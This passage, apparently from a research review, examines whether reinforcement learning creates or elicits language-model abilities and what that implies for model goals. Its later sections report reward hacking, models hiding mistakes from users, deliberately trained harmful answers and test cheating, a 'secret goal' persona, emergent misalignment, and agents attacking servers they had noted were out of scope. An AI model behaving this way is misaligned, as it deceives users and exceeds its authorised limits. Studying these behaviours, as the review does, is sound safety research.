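The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence". They recommend training on problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves in several, and selecting new ones as the model improves.

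This fits with GRPO learning only from groups with mixed results. The base model can sometimes solve problems at the edge of its ability, so the gains there are partly elicitation. The gains at 15 to 20 operations are closer to creation, because the base model almost never solved those problems and the trained model had practised only on shorter ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue use these results to reconcile the two camps. In their view, Yue and colleagues found no gain at large k because pretraining had already covered mathematics and coding well, while studies that found gains used less familiar tasks. This is plausible but hard to check on natural benchmarks, because nobody knows what pretraining covered.

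The researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between further supervised training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mostly supervised training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute for reinforcement learning worked better.

### How much prior exposure transfer needs

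A model may also need to apply an old skill in a new context. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this with arithmetic problems that could each be written in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one context but only two-operation problems in another, and varied how much of the data came from the second context. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, split equally between the two contexts.

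When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems in that context. The pretraining data included no long problems in that context, so simple examples were enough.

One percent is still a lot of data. If the shares refer to tokens, it is about 100 million tokens, and even 0.1% is about 10 million. A small model that has never seen a context may also have trouble using the context's vocabulary at all, which is rarely a problem for a model trained on much of the internet. The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning needs a starting point to build on, but the 1% threshold probably won't apply to other models.

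### Disagreement over composition

Research in 2026 supports part of Yuan and colleagues' account. Kong and colleagues started with a model that solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same number of steps on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills transfers less well to composed tasks.

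But Kong and colleagues' model had already seen composed solutions during supervised training, and some experiments suggest that this is essential. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. After supervised training that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements. Without the two-part examples, it brought none, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

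Ma and Anand (2026) come closest to a refutation in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models had to work out which program turns one coloured grid into another, using a language with 119 basic functions. They made sure that no single function could replace a combination of two. For instance, mirroring a grid both horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so that pair would not test composition.

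After supervised training on single functions, GRPO produced no successful compositions. When the supervised examples included genuine pairs, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared at 256 attempts. GRPO also didn't help the models compose three or four functions. Ma and Anand conclude that supervised data determines the limit on composition and that reinforcement learning only sharpens it. When they presented the work as a workshop poster, they had not yet released the full paper or code, so others could not check the details.

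The edge of competence may explain why these results differ from Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan's problems give the functions and their order, and training began with pairs, which the model could sometimes solve. *Select and Improve* began with chains of at least three parts. Ma and Anand's models had to find the right functions themselves from as many as 14,161 ordered pairs (119 × 119), so correct rollouts were probably very rare.

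*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with string functions like Yuan's. Reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Brief supervised training on compositions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total. However, the explanation doesn't account for Ma and Anand's GRPO runs that began with some successful pairs and still did not extend to deeper programs.

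The shape of a composition matters as well as its depth. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown problems as trees, with each branch a smaller calculation. Reinforcement learning led models to solutions with shapes they had not seen in training. The models mastered problems that split evenly into two parts before those that need a long chain, and they remained unreliable on right-leaning trees, even at the same depth.

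### What was new in each experiment

A claim that reinforcement learning created something new could refer to a new combination, procedure or context. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model already knew each function and learned to combine them. With 25 functions there are nearly ten million possible chains of five, so a general ability to compose is much more useful than any list of memorized combinations. Reinforcement learning created something new here at the level of whole problems, even though every step was familiar. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's longer word problems are new in the same sense.

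The Manufactoria programs come closest to a new procedure, because the model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving every test problem. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment are also new procedures, though each compresses steps the model already knew. The word problems show the weakest kind of novelty, since the model only had to apply a reasoning skill it already had to a new context. None of the experiments shows reinforcement learning producing a wholly new basic skill without something to build on. Whether a model could form a new goal by combining familiar parts is a separate question.

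All of these tasks are artificial. Their parts have clear boundaries, and a program can generate as many training problems as needed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that natural reasoning seldom divides so neatly. The models are also small, with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters in the three main experiments. A larger model may already combine skills well enough that reinforcement learning would add less.

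The researchers also designed the tasks to leave something to learn, so their results are evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, but not of how often it does it. The Manufactoria model trained on one group of 742 problems for hundreds of steps, with partial credit to get it started. Sun and colleagues point out that any single hard problem comes up much less often in a large mixed training set, so a model may never get past the long flat period.

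## Tool-using agents and frontier models

Most pass@k comparisons use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which write one answer per attempt. Developers now train their strongest models as agents. An agent takes an action, such as running a search or a program, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Yue and colleagues, who concluded that the base model limits what a trained model can solve, suggested that training over many turns might get past that limit.

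### What tools change

A tool can give a model information it never had. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model without the tool can produce a text containing the tool's output only by guessing that output token by token. If a database lookup returns a random six-digit number, a model without access guesses it about once in a million attempts, but a single call retrieves it. This advantage comes from the tool, since a base model that makes the same call gets the same number. A fair comparison between a base model and an RL-trained one therefore has to give both the same tools and the same number of turns.

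Tools also make later steps depend on earlier ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. It can't write the second query until it has read the first result, so a hundred separate attempts with one search each can't replace a single attempt with two searches.

Mistakes compound over a long task, as in the earlier 20-step examples, but an agent can see the results of its actions and use extra turns to repair some of its mistakes. If it has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each of 20 steps, repairing half of its mistakes raises its success rate from 12% to 36%, even though its first choice at each step is no better.

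### Search agents

Zhai and colleagues measure pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that each draw on two paragraphs of text. The model's only tool searched a set of ten paragraphs. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on one worked search for each of the same 200 questions. These are the results on 100 new questions of the film-director kind, with up to five searches per attempt:

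| Attempts (k) | Starting model (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| 64 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

Reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@1 and raised pass@64, which is the reverse of pass@k narrowing. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks that need a chain of searches.

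The evidence for an expansion is weak. The four-point gain consists of five questions gained and one lost, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the model gained three and lost three. The result also depends on when training stopped. At 150 steps earlier, pass@64 was 78%, one question above the starting model.

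Access to the search tool mattered far more than the training. Without searching, the starting model solved 3% of the questions in 64 attempts. With one search per attempt, it solved 67%, so most of the questions didn't need a chain of searches.

The contrast with imitation is more convincing. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation failed, and the reverse happened only once. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model narrowed because it copied very uniform examples.

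Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gains is closer to elicitation than their conclusion suggests. They think reinforcement learning shifted probability towards strategies the starting model already used. On all five gained questions, the starting model could find the linking name with its first search but failed to turn it into a good second query, whereas the trained model copied the name directly into that query. As with the nested string functions, the model had the parts and needed to learn to connect them.

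### Longer tasks and turn limits

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both already post-trained. The tasks were crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), revising programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling software functions (BFCL), querying databases (InterCode-SQL) and working at a command line (Terminal-Bench). With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of the starting models up to 128 attempts on every task. Two other training algorithms gave the same result.

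The lead depended on the number of turns. The table shows pass@8 for Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO, with the full turn limit in brackets:

| Task | Quarter of the turns: before (%) | After (%) | All turns: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL (24) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

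With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on all four tasks. Some grids are impossible to cross that quickly, but the trained model fell furthest behind on the programming problems, each of which a model can in principle solve with its first program.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations partway through a task and scored their next actions. The trained model chose better than the starting model in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When the researchers deliberately introduced a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training apparently made the model better at recovering from errors, which helps little when no turns are left.

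The scores may understate the quality of individual steps. In programming, Zhu and colleagues scored an action by how many tests the next program passed, so a rough first program would count as a poor step even if it produced useful feedback. Training with a fixed, generous turn limit also does little to reward early success. When they varied the limit during training, Qwen3-8B reached 45.5% in programming with a quarter of the turns and 66.8% with all of them.

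They also measured how probable the trained model's behaviour on Terminal-Bench was under the starting model. On average, the starting model gave one of the trained model's actions about a seventh of the probability it gave one of its own. Over a whole successful attempt, the differences compounded, making the text about 10^99 times more probable under the trained model than under the starting model. This factor doesn't measure the change in success rate, because much of it may reflect wording and a task usually has many acceptable solutions. But it is what one would expect if training mainly makes the model more reliable at chaining familiar steps.

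Zhu and colleagues' results are better evidence of creation at the level of whole tasks than the search agents' results, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers plot average pass@k without counting which problems each model gained or lost. They also limited sampling at each position to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The starting model can never produce a solution that needs a token outside that group, but training may have moved the token inside it. Repeating the test without this limit would show how much of the trained model's lead remains.

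### Agents that narrow or change little

Other research on agents gives less support to the view that reinforcement learning creates reasoning. A survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), argues that the base model's limits remain "largely unbreached" because the model learns only from its own attempts, there are very many possible actions, and rewards are rare. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a collapse in which an agent's reasoning becomes a template that depends less and less on the task. Average scores can look stable while this happens.

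Reinforcement learning also does not consistently teach agents to work through longer chains. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), a search agent averaged 2.27 turns before training and reached its six-turn limit in 32% of attempts afterwards. In *REDSearcher* (2026), an agent that already searched at length went from 100.6 tool calls per task to 90.1, while its average score rose from 47.4 to 51.3. Zhai and colleagues' agent levelled off at two searches both before and after training. Reinforcement learning seems to adjust the length of an agent's work to whatever earns reward, so a change in length alone does not show a new ability.

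### Task horizons with eight attempts

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, defined as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a 2025 online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, the person who posted the paper recalculated some of these horizons, counting a task as complete if any of eight attempts succeeded.

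| Measure | GPT-4 | o1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| Pass@8 | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

The poster reasoned that if reinforcement learning explained all the growth since 2023, the horizon at pass@8 should have improved barely half as much as at pass@1. It doubled about 2.7 times, compared with 3.0 times at pass@1. Greater reliability on tasks that GPT-4 could already do occasionally is therefore unlikely to explain all the growth.

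This doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied the rest. The poster offered alternative explanations, including that o1 had a better base model than GPT-4 and that reinforcement learning helps more on long tasks than on mathematics. The poster also called the calculation a "quick and dirty check" and said that the small difference between the two measures could be noise. The calculation used the models that led at pass@1, but a proper analysis would use those that led at pass@8. Eight attempts are also too few to detect the crossings that other experiments found at larger k.

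### The missing comparison at the frontier

The agents in the pass@k studies received little training by current standards. Zhai and colleagues generated 16,000 rollouts in total, with at most five searches each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes software-engineering training that generates 1,024 rollouts per step, with up to 200 turns each, and so passes that total in 16 steps. Results from small runs may not hold after much more training.

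Published results from larger models don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or elicits it. *SWE-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship model, with up to 200 turns and reports that it fixed 75.3% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. That score covers only the finished model. Before training, the developers also removed tasks that were too hard for the model, leaving mostly tasks it could already solve some of the time. Practice on those could still help with harder ones, but showing this would require testing the model at large k both before and after training.

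No laboratory appears to have published a test that compares a 2026 frontier model's pass@k at large k with that of its base model. Outsiders can't run this test when a company keeps the base model private. They could run it on DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model using only reinforcement learning and released in early 2025, but both models are well behind the current frontier.

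Even with access, comparing the base and final models would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because most developers put other training in between. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces several models that share one base model. In one line of models, supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the diversity of answers on GSM8K to 36% of the base model's. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept at least 71% on every task. Someone comparing only the base and final models could therefore attribute to reinforcement learning a loss that an earlier stage caused.

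Gains from reinforcement learning can also depend on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's answers. A useful frontier test would need the model from just before reinforcement learning as well as the original base model, because the base model may not know how to use tools or follow the required format.

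### Open mathematics problems

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a test on 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. With one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, a pre-release version of Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts, often with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. It solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four.

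Lucky guessing cannot explain proofs that pass Lean's checks, and Astra cannot have memorized the solutions, because none was known in August 2026. But Astra's base model might still write such a proof once in a thousand attempts. Epoch AI tested only finished systems, so its results can't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to find these proofs or made an existing ability reliable.

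The other models' failures don't help much with this. Each model had one attempt per problem, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95% (at 95% confidence). Astra may also differ from them in its pretraining as well as its reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) reports that two other models later proved one of an earlier set of ten Astra results in ordinary chat. They might have proved it sooner if someone had asked them to.

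The model was also only part of the system. According to Epoch AI's benchmark documentation, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the agent could hand work to subagents, keep notes, run computer algebra software, consult 476,000 mathematics papers and develop its proofs in Lean. Epoch AI did not measure how much each of these contributed.

Results from inside companies are even less informative, because the number of failures is unknown. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but did not disclose how many, or how much human guidance the model had. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems, many of them through the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Without a count of attempts, nobody can estimate even the finished model's success rate.

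A proper pass@k comparison, with 256 attempts at each of the 68 problems, would cost up to $5.2 million per model at $300 per attempt, the top of the range. Researchers could start with the problem that Astra solved six times out of six. If the model from just before reinforcement learning, with the same tools, failed 256 times in a row, its success rate would be below about 1.2%, and the case that reinforcement learning created the ability to solve that problem would be fairly strong. Regular successes would suggest that the ability came from pretraining, the intermediate training or the tools.

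Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier AI results on open problems an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to mathematical research. That is true whether reinforcement learning creates the ability or elicits it. If it only elicits abilities the model already has, then Astra's model could occasionally produce proofs for such problems before reinforcement learning, and its earlier training was enough to bring some problems that mathematicians had not managed to solve within its reach.

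## What the results imply about new goals

The pass@k experiments measure abilities, but people also use them to predict what trained models will try to do. The simplest version of the argument is reassuring:

1. Pass@k narrowing shows that reinforcement learning changes how often a model does things it could already do, and adds nothing new.
2. Models learn goals in the same way as they learn reasoning.
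3. Reinforcement learning therefore only changes how often a model shows dispositions it learned from human text, and gives it no new goals.

The conclusion is reassuring only if the dispositions in human text are fairly safe. Testing it takes more than finding one harmful answer, because a goal has to guide a model's behavior across varied situations.

### Who makes the argument

Researchers usually apply the reweighting claim only to reasoning, meaning the ability to solve problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what a trained model can solve, and *On the Limits of RLVR* calls RLVR "a conservative reweighting mechanism".

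In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reason from abilities to goals more carefully than most. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some model of what the people in it want. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If they are right, an AI system's goals are mostly the Assistant's goals, which derive from the people and fictional characters in the pretraining text.

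They give two reasons to expect this. First, reusing a persona is an easy way to satisfy the training objective, so training should do that before it builds goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Second, later training may mostly elicit what the model already has. The less a model learns during reinforcement learning, the more of its behaviour the personas should explain.

Marks and colleagues call the question of how much a model learns during post-training "very poorly understood" and cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues also expect the elicitation argument to weaken as developers do more post-training, although they did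 not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A shorter summary, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

People state the conclusion with fewer qualifications in online debate. One participant expects reinforcement learning to build on the agency of these personas rather than create a new source of agency.

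### The case that imitation matters most

In a 2026 online essay, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI argues more broadly that reinforcement learning adds comparatively little. In the researcher's view, language models get most of their capabilities from imitation, which includes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR's contribution is substantial but far smaller.

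Part of the case is that a right-or-wrong reward gives a model at most one bit of information for a whole answer, whereas pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token. The essayist estimates that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns, even if it used half of the computing time. A participant in another discussion similarly argues that if a model must generate about 1,000 tokens for each reward, reinforcement learning would have to make up 99.9% of training to provide as many scored events as pretraining does.

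The essayist also points out that models still reason in readable language. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so nothing in it keeps the chain of thought readable, and heavy reinforcement learning should gradually make it stranger. Companies also still buy examples for models to imitate. The essay cites several of the experiments on recovering the RL gain from the base model, and one in which researchers randomly changed a model's parameters and took a majority vote among the resulting versions.

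In the essayist's invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from 10^−100, the rate for random text, to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. In bits, imitation contributes about 322 and reinforcement learning about 10. Much of imitation's share goes to producing readable text, which every language model can do, so the difference is less striking than it looks.

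The essayist concedes that RLVR is very important in practice, since a model that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that works 0.1% of the time, and that the experiments are old by the field's standards and used open models well behind the frontier. The essayist is also open to ProRL's claim that long training finds new solutions, but doesn't think ProRL proved it.

The essayist's conclusion about alignment is much less reassuring than that of the numbered argument. Imitation produces models with recognizably human faults, such as the bad behavior of Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which the essayist believes had no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so models that gain abilities this way tend to pursue the score ruthlessly. Current models do this only sometimes, as the essayist would expect if RLVR supplies a small part of their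 abilities. More RLVR would dilute the decency that models learned from human text, although nobody knows how quickly. If a comparatively small amount already causes visible problems, the essayist considers that a bad sign for models trained with much more.

### How much a small change can do

A commenter objected that we can infer little about a model's goals from the share of its information that comes from pretraining. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, and these hardly affect whether the model is safe. Goals and general habits of reasoning might take very little information to specify and still determine most of what matters.

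The numbers support this objection. Choosing one of 1,000 possible goals takes about ten bits, and a training run with 16,000 rollouts and right-or-wrong rewards can supply up to 16,000 bits. Training may not use those bits to select a goal, but a lack of information would not prevent it from doing so.

The essayist replied that pretraining also teaches behaviour that looks goal-directed. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such a continuation can become an action. The commenter accepted that pretraining supplies many of the concepts, but doubted that this is very reassuring, because human text is extremely varied and training could combine and exaggerate parts of it in ways that are hard to predict.

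*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post from June 2026, makes a related claim about a model's parameters: "RLVR changes propensity, not lability". Propensity is roughly how strongly a model tends towards each behaviour, and lability is roughly which behaviours can easily change and which change together.

The post explains this using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small training step on one input changes a model's outputs on other inputs. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs that change together, each with a magnitude. According to the post, reinforcement learning adjusts the magnitudes and leaves the patterns almost fixed, while supervised fine-tuning rotates the patterns.

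The evidence comes from papers that compare parameters before and after training. In *The Path Not Taken*, RLVR rotated the main directions of a model's weights by about 5 degrees, and supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 50 degrees. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that RLVR leaves about 80% of parameters unchanged, compared with about 20% for supervised fine-tuning. The post presents the theory as "watercooler talk" and leaves open whether it holds over longer training.

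One reply cites ProRL and game-playing systems that reached superhuman level starting from no knowledge. The post's author tentatively answers that board games may differ from language because a system can learn to play well without first learning a rich set of concepts about the world. A separate comment argues that RLVR usually makes the easiest available change, such as getting a model to backtrack more often, but that "nothing prevents RLVR from burning in new behaviors from scratch" if the pressure is strong enough and no easier change is available.

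Even if the slogan is correct, it offers little reassurance about goals. A tendency to deceive users or cheat on tests is a propensity, and propensities are what reinforcement learning should change, according to the post. The changes are also small only in relative terms, since changing 20% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model means changing 1.4 billion of them.

### Whether models learn goals as they learn reasoning

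The comparison between goals and reasoning is partly right, because the training algorithm reinforces both in the same way. GRPO makes any feature of a rollout more common if rollouts with that feature receive above-average reward. Wen and colleagues used this fact to show that sound reasoning should become more common, and the same algebra applies to goals.

Suppose that in 1% of rollouts the model tries to pass the tests by any means, and in the other 99% it tries to solve the user's problem. The first kind earns a reward 95% of the time and the second kind 85%, because the first exploits flaws in the tests. The average reward is 0.851 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Rollouts with the test-passing motive therefore get an average advantage of about +0.28, and the rest get about −0.003. Training should make the rare motive more common, even though the reward doesn't measure motives.

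A program that checks answers can identify wrong answers, but it can't distinguish two motives that lead to the same answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that training therefore determines a model's motives much less than its actions. A model that is being nice and one that is only pretending behave identically in training, and differ only in situations that training did not cover. If both earn the same reward, GRPO gives them the same average advantage, so the reward does not favour either.

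Something else then determines which motive the model ends up with. It could be the mix of characters that the model had before reinforcement learning, in which case the reassuring argument would be right about where the motive came from. It could also be a side effect of other updates, since training on mathematics and code changes parameters that the model uses for everything. According to the post, a model's character is likely to drift when reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, with the caveats that the evidence is suggestive and that talk of motives may only be a human interpretation of patterns in behaviour.

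Results about reasoning are a weak guide to goals. The reward for a reasoning problem depends on whether the model solved it, but usually nobody has checked for the goals a model acquires.

### Frequency and conduct

A goal shows in what a model does regularly, but pass@k at large k measures only whether the model can do something at least once. Suppose a base model hides its mistakes from the user in 0.1% of rollouts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95%. By the standards of the pass@k experiments, this is pure elicitation, because the base model has a 98% chance of hiding a mistake at least once in 4,096 attempts, so its pass@k is almost as high as the trained model's.

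The two models would nevertheless be very different to work with. In 1,000 tasks, the base model would hide a mistake about once and the trained model about 950 times. Training would not need an extreme objective to produce this difference. The odds of hiding a mistake rise by a factor of about 19,000, which is the increase at the exact optimum for a reward of 1 and a penalty strength β of about 0.1. ProRL used a far weaker penalty.

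Whether the training creates anything new depends on whether the base model makes each choice in a task independently. Suppose an agent has 20 opportunities to hide or disclose a problem. If the choices are independent, the base model hides the problem all 20 times in about one of every 10^60 attempts, and the trained model does so in 36% of attempts. Sustained concealment would then be new as a whole, just as a long solution can be new even if each step is familiar. But if the base model adopts one character at the start and keeps it throughout the task, 0.1% of its attempts already contain the whole pattern, and training only selects it.

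A test described by Marks and colleagues shows why single answers can't settle this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and let the model fill in the result of the flip. In their example, heads led to a task the model preferred and tails to a harmful request. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It also favored the side tied to its preferred task in many of the 50 variants they tried, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails. The pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%.

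The pretrained model gives each of these answers about half the time, so measuring pass@k would reveal nothing new after a few attempts. The change was in how the answers related to the tasks. A model choosing sides at random would favour the preferred task in all 50 variants only about once in 10^15 tries. The result shows that a disposition can be absent from a pretrained model's ordinary behaviour even when every individual answer is common. It does not show that reinforcement learning produced the preference, because Claude's post-training included other methods.

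In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that had already been post-trained, and deliberately rewarded misbehaviour. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering disguised harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. In another, they trained it in coding environments it could exploit, and its rate of cheating on a set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

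They also tested whether character training would prevent this. Before the harmful training, they taught copies of the model a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. After 60 steps, these copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers almost as often as the model that had no character training. The copies also learned to cheat on the programming tasks.

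The character training still affected how the models reasoned. In 92% of the harmful answers from the character-trained copies, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other model. A character can therefore persist in what a model writes about itself even as its behavior changes.

Both kinds of misbehaviour occurred at measurable rates before training, so these are cases of elicitation. They are also closer to strong habits than to goals. Harmful answers barely increased when requests were worded plainly, partly because the researchers penalized them there. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for misbehaviour could be one factor in recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face's servers by OpenAI agents, who went ahead despite noting in their reasoning that it was out of scope. The experiments make this mechanism plausible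 but do not show that it caused any of the incidents.

### Harmful characters in human text

The reassuring argument also assumes that dispositions learned from human text are fairly safe. Pretraining data includes criminals, manipulators and much fiction about AI systems that turn against people. When Marks and colleagues began a Claude Opus 4 response with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. Because the opening suggested a secret goal, the result shows only that the model can produce this character, not that it tends to.

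Reinforcement learning can make such characters much more common. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini to write insecure code or give incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance, one narrow area at a time. When asked unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, the trained models often expressed malicious intentions or recommended illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had not been through safety training.

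A reward is a single number, so it can't specify a malicious character in any detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training succeeded by "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model". Some of the models even described such a character in their chains of thought, for example as a "bad boy persona".

They found more direct evidence in GPT-4o, which they made misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad advice. They examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. These models had learned by imitation, so the finding only indirectly supports the explanation of the reinforcement learning results.

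If the explanation is right, reinforcement learning did roughly what the reassuring argument says, and the outcome was still harmful. Still, a character elicited from human text is easier to recognize than an entirely new kind of goal, and it may be easier to remove. In one case, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

### What each kind of result implies

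The main results on reasoning have different implications for goals, but none of them settles whether reinforcement learning can create one:

| Result | What it shows about reasoning | What it implies about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k narrowing | Training makes some solutions more reliable while others become too rare to find | A rare disposition could become the usual one, and a common one could disappear |
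| Entropy collapse | Attempts become more alike, often early in training | Conduct may become more uniform, but entropy does not reveal what the model pursues |
| Sparse token changes | A few changed tokens account for most of the gain in accuracy | A small change to a model's output could redirect its conduct |
| Prolonged training | A small model kept its lead on a few tasks but lost more problems than it gained overall | Longer training gives dispositions more time to change, but these runs did not measure them |
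| Composition | Models learn to combine known skills in ways they were not shown | A model might also build a goal from familiar parts, which these tasks did not test |

Entropy collapse and sparse changes are the results most easily misread as reassuring. A model with low entropy is more predictable in familiar situations, which makes it easier to test, but it can be predictably deceptive. Sparse changes can still matter, because a single token can decide whether an agent reports an error or deletes the evidence. Counting changed tokens gives that choice the same weight as a choice between two synonyms.

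Results in which a model learns to solve new problems do not show that it gained new goals either. After training, Sun and colleagues' model could write Manufactoria programs that it had practically never produced before, but the prompt told it what each program should do. That model, like the models that learned to nest string functions, gained a new means of doing what someone asked. New abilities still matter for safety because they can make an existing disposition more dangerous, as when a model that sometimes tries to deceive people becomes good at planning.

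Marks and colleagues describe how a new goal could arise from familiar parts. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn a simple rule for trying out different characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then steer towards engagement, even if none of the characters wanted it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be unsophisticated, and they expect that developers could predict its aim from the training.

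This would be composition applied to goals. The characters all come from pretraining, but the rule for choosing among them is new. Pass@k would not detect the rule, because each answer could have come from an existing character. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that reinforcement learning could create a goal even if it only reweighted individual answers.

### Evidence from learned exploitation

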